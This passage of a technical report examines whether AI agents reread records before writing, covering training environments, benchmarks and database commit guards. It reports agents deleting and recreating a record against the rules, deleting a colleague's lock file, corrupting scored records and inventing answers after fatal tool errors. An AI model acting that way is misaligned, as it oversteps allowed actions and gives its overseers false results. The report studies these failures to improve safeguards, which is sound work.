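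| Feature | Agent World Model: prompts and Spotify excerpt | BehaviorPilot: airline and bank excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Version field | None | None |
| Last-modified time | In the database, but not in the playlist tool's answer | On bookings, computed from the booking ID; none on bank accounts |
| Error for a write based on an outdated copy | None | None |
| Other errors | The prompt bans the usual ways of returning them | For duplicate bookings and ineligible transfers |
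| Changes by other users during a task | None | None |

This is a small sample. Wang and colleagues have released their 1,000 environments, and some may contain version fields that the Spotify excerpt lacks. Szot and colleagues print their prompts but no generated schema. They ask for a data model that covers every possible interaction, so some of their apps could include a version field that nobody specifically requested.

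The prompts for Agent World Model would make a version check awkward even if the model included one. Tools may take parameters from the address, query string or body of a request, but not from its headers, where If-Match belongs. A tool could still accept a version number in the body, as fulfillmenttools does, but it would have no normal way to reject an outdated one, because the coding prompt forbids error handling and the standard functions for returning a status code such as 409 or 412.

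The same prompt requires every tool to update a record by fetching it, changing its attributes and saving it. This closely resembles the update_event wrapper from the section on version numbers, without the ETag, and it would miss a colleague's change in the same way.

If a tool returned a conflict error, the agent might not get a chance to respond. The training software requires a non-error response to every call, and ends the attempt with a reward of zero when it detects a server error. Wang and colleagues intended this rule for timeouts and internal failures, and it saves computing time. It is unclear whether a 412 would count as a server error, so a developer would have to check before adding conflict errors to these environments.

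The Spotify excerpt also includes collaborative playlists, but only one user ever edits them. One column marks a playlist as collaborative, and one of the sample tasks is to create a collaborative playlist for a road trip, but every operation runs as user 1. One tool is described as returning playlists "owned by or shared with the current user", but its code returns only those that user 1 owns.

BehaviorPilot's bank comes closer to a real safeguard. The agent can check whether a transfer is allowed, and the tool that makes the transfer repeats the check before it changes any balance. This second check is a commit guard, which decides at the moment of writing whether the write may take effect. In a real bank, it matters because another payment may have emptied the account since the first check. In BehaviorPilot's bank, only the agent's own calls can change the balance, so an agent that has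 just passed the first check will also pass the second if it sends the same details. The airline has the same limitation, because it records how many seats are left on each flight but no other passenger ever buys one.

### A customer who can also change things

τ²-bench, a benchmark Barres and colleagues released in 2025, is a partial exception. A language model plays a customer who talks to the agent, and in the telecom tasks the customer has tools too. The agent can change the customer's account, and the customer can change settings on the phone, for example by turning off airplane mode. Both kinds of change affect whether the phone works, so the agent is not the only writer. The agent can even have a stale read, for example if the customer reports that mobile data is off and later turns it on.

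The two sides take turns, however, so they can never write at the same moment. The customer can act only while the agent is waiting for a reply. If the agent reads an account and updates it without messaging the customer in between, nothing can change in the check-use gap. The customer also can't cause the kind of lost update that erased the fraud flag.

The customer also rarely changes anything without the agent knowing, because the agent has usually asked for the change. Huang and colleagues give some of their own simulated customers private tools, and instruct them to use a tool only after the agent has requested the action and then to report the result. To resemble the ticket example, a customer would have to switch to another phone plan on the company's website while the agent was working on the old one, and not mention it.

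*STT-Arena* classes τ²-bench as a static environment, which is a little harsh for the telecom tasks but fair if "static" means that nothing changes without the agent's involvement. It puts two other popular benchmarks in the same class: BFCL, which tests function calling, and VitaBench, which covers deliveries, shops and travel. Huang and colleagues test their agents on these three benchmarks, and Xu and colleagues use τ²-bench, VitaBench and an earlier version of BFCL. A developer who added other writers to a training environment would probably see little benefit in those scores.

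## Does training without other writers teach agents not to check?

An agent that learns to use tools in a single-writer environment never comes across a colleague's edit, so one might expect it to stop looking for them. The argument for this has four steps:

1. If nobody else can write, a second read of an unchanged record tells the agent nothing.
2. The second read costs a step, tokens and time.
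3. Training that rewards success and penalises length therefore makes second reads rarer.
4. The agent keeps the habit when it moves to a service with other writers.

The first two steps are nearly true by definition. The third depends on the reward, and nobody seems to have tested the fourth directly.

### What a second read tells the agent

In a deterministic environment with one writer, an agent can usually work out what a record contains from its first read and its own later writes. But a tool may have side effects the agent doesn't expect, so reading a record after changing it can still be useful.

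The first answer may also no longer be in the agent's context. During training, *Agent World Model* (2026), the pipeline from the previous section that generates 1,000 environments, shows the model only its last three turns. An agent that looked up a playlist five turns ago has to look it up again. This teaches the agent to reread a value that has disappeared from its context, but a stale value is still there and looks correct.

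### When a second read pays

An agent should read a record again before writing if

(risk without the read − risk with it) × loss from a stale write > cost of the read

The risk is the chance that the record changes between the agent's last read and its write. For the busy ticket, edited every 20 minutes on average, it was 9.5% over the two-minute gap. If the agent reads the ticket again five seconds before writing, the risk falls to 1 − exp(−5/1200), or about 0.4%. The extra read removes 9.1 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if avoiding one stale write is worth more than 1/0.091, or about 11, extra reads.

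| Situation | Risk without a second read | Risk with one | A stale write must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, one edit a minute | 86% | 8% | 1.3 reads |
| Busy ticket, one edit every 20 minutes | 9.5% | 0.4% | 11 reads |
| Quiet ticket, one edit a day | 0.14% | 0.006% | 750 reads |
| Training with one writer | 0% | 0% | No loss is large enough |

If a read takes five seconds, the break-even loss is just under a minute for the busy ticket and about an hour for the quiet one. These are average losses over all changes, including harmless ones. If only one change in five matters, the break-even loss for a change that matters is five times as large. For the busy ticket that is still less than five minutes, and recovering a wrongly paid refund takes longer.

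A conditional write with the version token from the second read handles the remaining 0.4%. A token from the first read would prevent lost updates to the ticket for the whole two minutes, so the agent needs the second read only to catch changes the token doesn't cover, such as a change to the refund policy or a payment that goes out through another service before the agent updates the ticket.

The rule assumes that fresh information leads to a better write. In one experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents working on coding tasks wrote to one shared record. Work was corrupted in 40.6% of cases when every agent kept reading the record, and in 29.1% when one agent stopped reading after the fifth step. The agents with fresh reads all saw the same state and proposed overlapping patches. *S-Bus* calls this a degenerate case that its system avoids, but it shows that reading a record doesn't by itself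 coordinate the agents who write to it.

In the last row of the table, the rule never favours a second read, so an agent that skips one is behaving correctly for its environment.

### How rewards make second reads rarer

Some rewards explicitly penalise extra steps. *StateAlign* (2026) multiplies the reward by 0.8 for each step the required action is delayed, and also penalises extra calls. *WM-R1* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, penalises attempts that run well past a length budget. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) is more lenient. It gives a task that needs four calls a budget of six, so an agent can make two extra calls without penalty.

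The size of the penalty for a second read would matter even if a developer added other writers. Suppose *StateAlign*'s discount applied to the busy ticket, and any change to the ticket made the attempt fail. Without a second read, the agent would succeed 90.5% of the time, for an average reward of 0.905. With one, it would succeed 99.6% of the time but receive only 0.8 for each success, for an average of 0.797. A second read would raise the average reward only if the risk of a change were above about 20%.

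Even a small penalty can have a large effect in Group Relative Policy Optimization, the training method from the previous section, because the method divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all 16 attempts at a task succeed, and the eight that included a second read each lose 0.01. The rewards are 0.99 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the advantages are −1 and +1. A penalty of 0.5 would have given the same advantages. If some attempts fail, the failures account for most of the spread and a small penalty has little effect. It therefore has the most influence on tasks the agent has already mastered.

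*Agent World Model* has no length penalty, so a second read does not affect the reward unless the agent runs into the 20-turn limit. Claude 4.5 Sonnet took a median of six steps per task but exceeded the limit on 13.7% of tasks. On those, one more read could make the agent lose its reward.

*CUA-Gym* (2026) trained agents to use desktop and web applications with a step limit alone and no length penalty, and their attempts became 33–45% shorter without losing performance. The agents packed several actions into one turn, and did not necessarily read less. They packed predictable sequences, such as opening a menu and choosing "Export", but waited for the result when it depended on a network response or a dialog box they had to inspect. So training can teach an agent to look where the environment is uncertain, but in a single-writer environment it can safely predict stored records.

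The most direct measurement of repeated reads comes from robotics. In *RoboHarness-RL*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control simulated robot arms through tool calls. They counted consecutive identical calls that could not produce a new result, such as repeated queries when nothing had moved. Reinforcement learning cut these from 10.4% to 2.8% on one benchmark and from 9.1% to 5.7% on another. On tasks the model could solve both before and after training, read-only queries fell from 12.7 to 7.3 per attempt on the first benchmark and barely changed on the second. Success rates rose on both benchmarks, so the reads that training removed were unnecessary.

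This supports the third step of the argument, with two reservations. First, the reward included a penalty for long stretches of querying without moving the robot, and the experiment doesn't separate the penalty's effect from that of the rest of the training. Second, many of the repeated calls were mistakes, such as resubmitting an invalid calculation until the budget ran out. An agent could stop making these mistakes and still reread a ticket after two minutes of other work.

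### Three things training might have done

An agent that fails to check may have one of three problems, and they call for different remedies.

| Problem | How training causes it | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was never taught to check | Second reads make no difference to the reward | It rereads as often after training as before |
| The agent was taught not to check | Second reads lower the reward | It rereads less often after training |
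| The agent can't recognise a conflict message | No tool ever returns one | It treats a 409 or 412 as a success or a network fault |

If training has no penalty or tight limit on steps, the third step of the argument shows only that the agent was never taught to check. It keeps whatever habits it had before, and an instruction or a few examples might be enough to bring them out. An agent that was taught not to check has to unlearn that behavior. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool calls early in training can make a model avoid tools altogether, before it learns when they help.

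The third problem can occur with any reward, even in an agent that rereads diligently, so developers who look only at how often an agent rereads would miss it.

### Whether the habit carries over

No published experiment appears to have trained one model on the same tasks with and without other writers and then compared how often it checks. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes close by training models on tasks that change midway, but it compares them with untrained models rather than with models trained on unchanging versions of the tasks. The claim that agents carry the habit of not checking over to real services is therefore an inference.

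The best indirect evidence concerns tool messages. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in a sandbox where tools always worked, then tested it with tools that didn't. In one test, a tool returned a notice that it was obsolete, with the name of a replacement. In another, a necessary tool failed and had no alternative, so the right response was to say the task could not be done. The table shows results for models trained to imitate successful examples.

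| Model | Change in accuracy when a tool redirects the agent | Correct refusals after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −8.5 points | 12.2% |
| Trained on clean examples only | −45.3 points | 0.2% |
| Trained with 30% altered examples | −5.3 points | 99.6% |

The models with clean training often treated the redirect as confirmation that their call had worked, and carried on with their original plan. Some of the drop from −8.5 to −45.3 may be because a weaker model has less accuracy to lose, but that doesn't explain the refusals. Clean training nearly eliminated a behaviour that the original model had shown at least occasionally.

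Reinforcement learning did less harm. Models trained that way, also without redirects, switched to the new tool as soon as they received a message to do so. After a fatal error, they typically acknowledged the failure but then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues suggest they did this because the training rewards are based on the assumption that every problem has a solution.

None of these tests includes a second writer. They make it plausible that an agent trained in a clean environment would mishandle a 412 error, especially if it learned by imitation. They offer less evidence about silent changes, which produce no error message.

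### What else goes unpractised

Agents need more than rereading to work alongside other writers, and an agent with an environment to itself gets little or no practice in several of the other skills.

| Skill | In the ticket example | Why one writer gives no practice |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Keep "fraud-review" when adding a tag | The record never contains an edit the agent didn't make |
| Reporting a conflict | Tell the user that a colleague has flagged the case | Stopping to report earns no reward |
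| Leaving others' work alone | Don't delete the flag because it blocks the refund | Nobody else depends on the records |
| Noticing who made a change | See that a colleague added the flag | Every change is the agent's own |

Verifiers that penalise side effects, like those of Szot and colleagues in the previous section, give agents some practice in leaving unrelated records alone. The last row could cause a less obvious problem. If a value changes unexpectedly during training, one of the agent's own calls must have caused it, so undoing the change is sensible. On a real ticket desk, the same response would remove a colleague's correction.

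Practising one of these skills may not help much with the others. When Lv and colleagues added only examples of redirects and similar feedback, the model handled redirects well but refused after 1.7% of fatal errors. With only examples of fatal errors, it refused 99.2% of the time but still lost 36.5 points on redirects. Adding HTTP 412 responses to an environment therefore may not teach an agent to leave a colleague's lock alone.

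### Knowledge, instructions and tools

Models may not need synthetic environments to learn how to handle concurrency, since they have read many pages about Git and HTTP and can explain what a merge conflict is. However, Yang and colleagues argue in their position paper on multi-agent systems that pretraining data contains little about being refused a lock or recovering from an aborted write, although they don't measure this. Knowing about a problem also doesn't guarantee the right action. The agent that deleted Git's lock file in ClashBench presumably knew what the file was for. In *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 cases in which new information invalidates something an assistant remembers, models could recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the new information.

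Developers can also tell the agent to check. Yang and colleagues consider such prompts easy to add but brittle, and leave open whether prompting can be enough. ClashBench's general request to protect other work had only a modest effect, but "read the ticket again before you change it" names a specific action and should be easier to follow. But an agent would follow it for quiet tickets too. In the simulated world that Wu and colleagues used to test ERRAND, an agent that rechecked its knowledge at every opportunity spent 70.7% of its steps on checks. ERRAND checks only when the expected value of a check exceeds that of the step it displaces, and it spent 11.0% of its steps on checks when it had no limit. Even with a limit, its success rate was 4.5 percentage points higher than that of the constant checker.

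The strongest objection is that tools can make up for an agent's failure to check. If the update tool requires a version token, a write from an old copy fails whatever the agent's habits are. The notices in Lyu and colleagues' system reach even an agent that never rereads. With tools like these, an agent's reluctance to reread matters much less, but its response to a rejected write matters more, and a single-writer environment doesn't teach that either.

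### EnvProbe

Software can also choose which values an agent should recheck, without any training. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, present a system of this kind called EnvProbe. The agent keeps a list of beliefs about its environment, such as whether a tool is available or a door is locked. Before each action, EnvProbe scores every belief by adding four numbers between 0 and 1:

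- how important the belief is to the task
- how closely the next action depends on it
- how long ago the agent last checked it, reaching the maximum after ten steps
- how unsure the agent says it is

If the highest-scoring belief passes a threshold and the agent has checks left in its budget, the agent looks up that belief's true value and plans again. Each check takes a step that the agent could have used for the task.

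Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in three simulated worlds whose state changes during the task. They measured the share of beliefs that were correct at the end.

| World | EnvProbe | Checks at fixed intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that depend on one another | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| Navigation and movable objects | 34.1% | 30.3% |

The accuracy of the agent's picture of the world depended most on the first two signals. In the world of dependent tools, accuracy fell to 27.1% without task importance and to 31.0% without dependence on the next action, but only to 40.5% without the time since the last check. Leaving out the agent's stated uncertainty raised accuracy to 48.8%. A model can be entirely confident in a stale value, so its stated uncertainty is a poor guide to where the errors are. But the same change cut task success from 20.5% to 8.2%.

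These results are weaker than they look. Song and Cai state that EnvProbe beats agents that never check, but they mainly compare it with agents that check at fixed intervals. Their only accuracy figure for an agent that never checks, 38.7% in the navigation and object worlds, is higher than EnvProbe's 34.1%. The two figures may come from different sets of runs, since another method's score also differs between comparisons. In the world of dependent tools, where EnvProbe gained most, none of its checks counted as correcting a wrong belief. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations of the scorer, but the largest gain still has no clear explanation.

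## Do current agents check before they write?

A direct way to test whether agents check before they write is to change a record while an agent is working and see what it does next. Three papers from 2026 report experiments of this kind, using web forms, a folder of documents and coding tools.

### A clinic session that moves

Kadu and colleagues ran their main experiments in September 2026 in a simulated workplace with a mailbox, a calendar, a booking portal and an insurance portal. The agent works in a browser. At each step, the model receives the task, the current page, and a list of its earlier actions and short notes. It doesn't receive earlier pages, so an old value stays in its context only if the model wrote it in a note or entered it in a form.

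In the clinic task, a user asks the agent to book a patient into a vaccination session. The agent has to find the patient's email address in the mailbox, check her calendar for clashes, and note the status of another appointment. The portal's sessions page lists each session's clinic, and the agent has to choose that clinic in the booking form.

| Step | Event | Location on the sessions page |
|---|---|---|
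| 1 | The agent opens the sessions page | Northgate Main |
| 2 | The agent opens the booking form, and the session moves | Riverside Annexe |
| 3 | The agent chooses a clinic and a time | Riverside Annexe |
| 4 | The agent reaches the review page | Riverside Annexe |
| 5 | The agent submits the booking | Riverside Annexe |

The agent isn't told about the change, but it can reread the sessions page at any time. Because of when the change happens, an agent that rereads the page just before opening the form still gets the old location, so it has to check again while filling in the form. During development, even the scripted agent that Kadu and colleagues had written as their model of good behaviour failed for this reason. A revised script that reread the page from inside the form completed all ten tasks they tried it on.

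Claude Opus 5 attempted 16 bookings with each of three versions of the review page.

| Extra information on the review page | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to verify the session, with a link to its record | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, plus the current location | 15 of 16 |

Without extra information, Opus 5 booked the old clinic every time. With the reminder, it followed the link in only one of the 16 runs. When the page displayed the location, it nearly always went back and corrected the form. In the one failed run, it never submitted a booking.

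Unlike the reminder, the displayed location visibly contradicts the form and saves the agent from having to open another page. Kadu and colleagues can't separate these effects. Opus 5 probably wasn't short of steps, since it had used an average of about 27 of its 48 permitted actions in earlier versions of the clinic task. The reminder also came from a web page, not from the user. Agents have good reason to be wary of instructions on web pages, because attackers can plant them there, and that wariness may make a model less likely to follow a sensible one.

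### An insurance limit that changes

In the insurance task from the first section, the correct payment depends on the policy's current limit. The agent reads the limit, which then changes when the agent opens the approval form. In half of the runs, the review page showed the current policy record again, including the limit but not the amount to approve.

| Model | Successful approvals, nothing extra | Runs that reread the policy after the change, nothing extra | Successful approvals, current policy shown |
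|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Sonnet 5 succeeded unaided only in the run where it reread the policy. In the other nine runs, it approved exactly the amount the old limit implied. One customer got 1,400 when the new limit allowed 3,575, and another got 2,240.59 when the limit had fallen to 1,400. In the runs with the two Claude models, the limit typically changed about 20 seconds after the agent last opened the policy page, and the agent approved the claim about 76 seconds after that. This gap is a little shorter than the two minutes in the ticket example.

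No model approved an outdated amount when the current policy was on the page, so the failures in the last column had other causes. Sonnet 5 approved the right amount in all ten runs but once put its closing report in the wrong format. Gemini failed five runs because it reached the limit of 40 actions without approving anything.

### Why Opus 5 checked in one task and not the other

The tasks differ most obviously in their wording. The insurance instruction defines the limit as the one on the policy record "as it stands when you approve", and warns that an approval is final. The clinic instruction only mentions that the sessions page lists where each session runs. Kadu and colleagues acknowledge that the insurance wording may have encouraged checking, and Opus 5 behaved as if it had taken the phrase literally. In eight of the ten unaided runs, it reached the review page and then went back.

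But the tasks differ in other ways too. The limit determines the answer to the insurance task, whereas the clinic is one of several fields in the booking. A vaccination session also rarely changes buildings during a booking, so an agent might reasonably see more need to check the limit. Running the clinic task with "as it stands when you confirm" added, and the insurance task without its phrase, would separate the effect of the wording from these other differences, but the experiments didn't do this.

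Wording can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 5 and Gemini got the same insurance instruction and almost never reread the policy. The comparison between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is fairly well controlled, since both used the same software to work on the same ten claims in the same order. Gemini received screenshots differently and had different settings, so its lower score may not be entirely due to the model.

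### What such small samples can show

Kadu and colleagues chose their comparisons in advance and made them task by task. In 13 of the 16 clinic tasks, Opus 5 succeeded when the location was displayed and failed with only the reminder. In the other three, the two results matched. If the display made no difference, each of the 13 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 13 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002, which is the p-value in the table.

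| Comparison | Tasks favouring more information | Tasks favouring less | p-value | After correction for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Opus 5: location or reminder only | 13 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| Clinic, Opus 5: reminder or nothing | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Insurance, Sonnet 5: policy or nothing | 8 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| Insurance, Gemini: policy or nothing | 5 | 0 | 0.063 | Outside the set of 12 |

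The correction is necessary because running many tests will produce some low p-values by chance. It multiplies the lowest of the 12 p-values by 12, the next lowest by 11, and so on. Sonnet 5's p-value is the third lowest, so it is multiplied by 10, which puts it above the usual threshold of 0.05.

That seems harsh on the Sonnet result. Five of the 12 tests belonged to experiments the team never finished or never started, and each counts as a test that found nothing. Without them, the corrected value would be 0.039. A correction should prevent people from choosing which tests to count after seeing the results, but the team also settled the list of 12 only after the insurance results were in. The increase from one success to nine, with none of the ten claims going the other way, is probably real. Gemini's five out of five is weaker evidence, and with only five tasks that differed, the test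 could not have reached 0.05.

The samples are large enough to show that Opus 5 behaved differently in the two tasks. By a standard 95% interval, its true success rate could be as high as about 19% on the bookings, where it succeeded in 0 of 16, and as low as 72% on the claims, where it succeeded in 10 of 10. The samples can't show how it would behave in a third task, because all 16 bookings came from one template and all ten claims from another.

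The record also changed in both halves of every main comparison, so the experiments measure how much extra information helps, not how much harm the change does. The few control runs suggest that Opus 5 would not have failed the clinic task if nothing had moved. It made all three bookings in which an unrelated session moved, although the review page showed the correct location in those runs. In the insurance task, each model succeeded in its one run without any change and in all three runs where somebody else's policy changed. The errors themselves are better evidence, because an agent that approves 2,240.59, the exact figure that follows from the old limit, has almost certainly used the old limit.

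The scoring could also be wrong, since tests of this kind go wrong easily. Kadu and colleagues found 11 faults in their own system during development, one of which would have thrown out 25 genuine failures as invalid runs. The same team separately wrote a second scoring program, which agreed with the first on every run in the tables above, though it assumed that the patient's calendar was free. The system was less reliable at catching deliberate tampering. When a Gemini agent corrupted 39 copies of the records, the system accepted 12 as clean. This hardly affects the results here, because nobody had a reason to falsify the records, but training a model against such a scorer could reward it for doing so.

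### Other changes, tested less strictly

The same team had tried the clinic task earlier under looser rules. In 24 runs with Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, the clinic moved with no announcement, and no agent went back to the sessions page after the change. Only four of these runs used Fable 5.1, and it booked the old clinic in all four. When a pop-up announced the move and gave the new location, Opus 5 booked correctly in seven of eight runs.

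A separate exploratory set covers more kinds of change, in a clinic, a hotel and a travel office. Opus 5 handled 17 of the 26 variants well, succeeding in 53 of 55 runs. On the other nine, it succeeded in three of 23 runs. Those nine include cases where somebody else takes a hotel room after the agent chooses it but before it books, and where a request's details change after the agent has read them. Kadu and colleagues grouped the nine together because the agent had failed on them, which partly explains the low figure. Many of the runs also repeated the same case, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Still, the set usefully qualifies the 0 of 16 result, because the model coped with most changes and failed consistently on a few.

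In one case in the set, a service accepts a write but stores a different value. Opus 5 reread the record and noticed the wrong value in every run that the team compared, but it did not always respond well. When it could still revise its choice, it repaired the record in seven of seven runs. When the value changed at submission and the form no longer allowed amendments, it failed in three of three. It deleted the record and created a new one, which the rules forbade, although it could have reported the problem instead.

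### Answers from documents that have changed

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents reread documents before answering a question. Their benchmark, ConcordBench, contains 40 questions from HotpotQA, a public collection in which each answer depends on facts from more than one document. The documents are files in a folder. The agent can search and read them and submit an answer, but it can't write to them.

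Before each run, the software replaces facts that the answer depends on, such as dates or names, with plausible false ones. As soon as the agent reads a false version, the software restores the true one. The agent can then answer correctly only if it opens the file again, because its context still contains the false version. If the agent tries to answer before all the facts are restored, the software intercepts the answer, restores the rest and lets the agent continue.

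The benchmark compares several ways of helping the agent. An alert adds a line to the next tool result naming the modified file. In the stricter version, the agent can't answer until it has viewed both the old and new versions of the changed lines. The last method is Concord, a program that repairs the context itself. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
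|---|---|---|---|
| Files never change | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Files change, no help | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent must view the changes | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord repairs the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Unlike the clinic and insurance tasks, this experiment also tested the models on files that stayed the same. All three models answered everything correctly on those files, so the changes caused the loss of 16 to 25 correct answers in the second row.

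The second row may overstate how well the models do, because HotpotQA's questions come from Wikipedia and a model that remembers the true fact from training could answer correctly without reopening the file. On the other hand, the test is hard on an agent that rereads the file before answering, since some facts change only at the moment it answers. The software had to intercept the answer in 28 of the 40 runs with GLM 5.2 and no help.

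Liu and colleagues examined GLM 5.2's runs with the alert. In 18 of them the model read a file again after the alert, and it then answered correctly 17 times. In the other 22, more than half of the runs, it read nothing more after being told that a file had changed, and it answered correctly six times. In 14 of those 22 runs the alert came only as the agent was trying to answer, when it had presumably already settled on an answer. This resembles the clinic reminder, which Opus 5 followed once in 16 runs. Both hints were easy to supply, but they helped only when they led the agent to read again.

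Making the agent view the changes worked better, but Sonnet 5 then processed 83% more text than it did with no help. With Concord, it processed about 15% less than with no help.

Concord tracks where each piece of an agent's context came from. When the agent reads lines from a file, Concord records the file, the lines and a fingerprint of the contents. If somebody makes a small edit to those lines, such as changing a few words without changing the passage's length, Concord replaces the old text in the agent's context with the new. If the edit is larger, Concord removes the old text and requires the agent to read the file again.

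The perfect score is therefore weak evidence about whether models check, because Concord leaves them nothing to check. The score also depends on Concord detecting every edit, and the prototype detects only edits made through one particular tool. Concord also doesn't correct anything the agent derived from the old text, such as a summary or a plan. In the clinic task, the agent's only memory was its own notes, so a system like Concord would have corrected the page the agent read but left "Northgate Main" in the notes.

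ConcordBench grades only the answers agents give, so it doesn't show how they handle writes. A model might take more care before an action it can't reverse, such as erasing a colleague's work or paying a claim, than before an answer that could mislead a user. Opus 5's insurance runs are consistent with that, but it never looked again in the clinic runs, where its bookings also had consequences.

### Two writers editing one file

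The coding experiment had much more favourable results. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three programs that let a model work on a developer's files. In one experiment, another writer edits a file after the agent has read it but before the agent writes to it.

One of the experiment's two kinds of runs was scripted, with a fixed sequence of tool calls replacing the model. These runs tested whether the software would stop an outdated write regardless of a model's output.

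| How the agent writes | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own write tool | Rejects the outdated write | Overwrites the other edit | Overwrites the other edit |
| A shell command | Overwrites the other edit | Overwrites the other edit | Overwrites the other edit |

Claude Code's write tool has the kind of commit guard recommended for calendar tools in the section on version numbers, but shell commands bypass it.

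In the other runs, a real model, gpt-6.1-sol, made the decisions in all three programs. The other writer's edit survived in all 99 valid runs. The model either read the file again before writing or added its text to the end of the file, so the missing check in two of the three programs did no damage in these runs.

The 99 runs can't all be counted as cases where the agent read again before writing, because appending text preserves what others have written even if the agent doesn't know it is there. A request to "add this tag" would have saved the fraud flag in the ticket example in the same way. Zero failures in 99 runs also doesn't rule out a failure rate of about 3%, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of runs suggests because Li and colleagues repeated each set-up five times. Even so, gpt-6.1-sol behaved very differently from the agent in the clinic task, which never checked.

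### The record being written and the records behind it

Much of the disagreement between these experiments may come from whether the agent wrote to the same place it had read from. In the coding test, it read and wrote the same file, so the danger was a lost update. In the clinic and insurance tasks, it read one record and wrote to another, so the danger was a decision based on outdated information. Agents seem to recheck what they are about to change, or have just changed, more readily than the information that led them to change it. This also fits the case where the service stored the wrong value, since Opus 5 reread its own write every time.

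A model may develop such a habit through constant practice in coding, even when it works alone. To edit a file, it needs the current text to know where its change goes, and an edit that refers to text no longer in the file usually fails. Nothing similar makes it reread a sessions page after it has picked a clinic.

This remains a conjecture, because the experiments also differ in model, software and subject. Opus 5's ten insurance runs are an exception, and in ClashBench, described in the section on locks, agents replaced files that other programs were using even after seeing the conflict. A proper test would give one model the same task twice, changing the record it writes to in one run and the record it relies on in the other. If the conjecture holds, it would limit the value of version tokens, which protect the record that agents already tend to reread but not the records behind the decision.

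How new information arrives also matters. Models used a current value nearly every time it was shown to them, but often ignored a hint to look for one. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026), which Kadu and colleagues cite, supports this on a larger scale. Agents that received more information about what had happened between their steps gained 17 to 48 percentage points on 100 browser tasks with changing content. People who build services can easily add a review page that repeats the current limit, but this helps less when an agent calls an API, which has no review page unless somebody adds one to the tool.

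### What the results suggest about training

The previous section distinguished agents that never learned to check from agents that learned not to. Opus 5 looks more like the first kind. It rereads a policy when the instruction refers to the moment of approval, so it can check but needs a cue. Sonnet 5 didn't respond to the same instruction, which fits either description. Deciding between them would require measuring the same model before and after its training on tools, and these experiments tested only finished models.

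These results also don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary work, because every main run contained a change that mattered. Suppose an agent never rereads anything and handles tickets like the busy one from the first section, which has a 9.5% chance of changing in two minutes. If one change in five matters to the decision, the agent goes wrong on 1.9% of tickets. The same agent would score zero on a benchmark like the clinic task. At work, it would make about four wrong decisions a day if it handled 200 tickets, and the developer would see no error messages.

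## Which changes should stop a write, and where to put the check

Current agents don't reliably reread a record before acting on it, so a developer may prefer to have software check for changes at the moment of the write. The software then needs a rule for which changes should stop the write. Stopping it after any change blocks many writes that would have been fine.

Suppose an agent reads that a snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset, has passed validation, and decides to promote it so that other programs start using it. The snapshot's record was at version 17 when the agent read it and is at version 18 when the agent writes. That increase could mean that somebody added an audit note, in which case the promotion is still fine. It could also mean that a second validation failed, in which case promoting the snapshot would spread bad data.

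### Three commit guards

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, use this case to compare three commit guards:

- A global guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed since the agent's read.
- A version guard blocks it if this record has changed. An If-Match header does the same over HTTP.
- A condition guard ignores version numbers and tests the facts that the action depends on. For a promotion, the snapshot must have passed validation, must not be promoted already, and must be intact, and the policy must allow the promotion.

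| Change before the promotion | Version | Global guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails | 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Somebody adds an audit note | 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring program saves a note elsewhere | 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

In a database, the guard can be part of the write itself. Here are simplified versions of the version guard and the condition guard:

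```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 41 AND version = 17

UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 41 AND validation = 'passed' AND promoted = false
  AND policy = 'allowed' AND integrity = 'ok'
```

If the WHERE condition fails, the database changes nothing. It checks the condition and writes the row in one step, so no other writer can change that row in between.

### What ShiftGuard measured

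Zheng and colleagues' test system, ShiftGuard, covers sixteen operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone a role. It pairs changes that make an action unsafe with similar changes that don't. Three models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B) each proposed 1,152 actions, or 3,456 in total. The team saved these proposals and replayed them under every guard, so differences between the guards can't come from a model changing its answers between runs.

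The team also built the sixteen operations on a PostgreSQL database. In the main test there, a script always proposed the correct action for the data it had read, and a second writer changed the data at the worst possible moment. Each guard faced 3,520 attempts. The change made the action unsafe in 1,600 and was harmless in another 1,600. In the remaining 320, nothing changed.

| Check | Unsafe writes, all attempts | Harmless changes blocked | Median time |
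|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Read again, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Global guard | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
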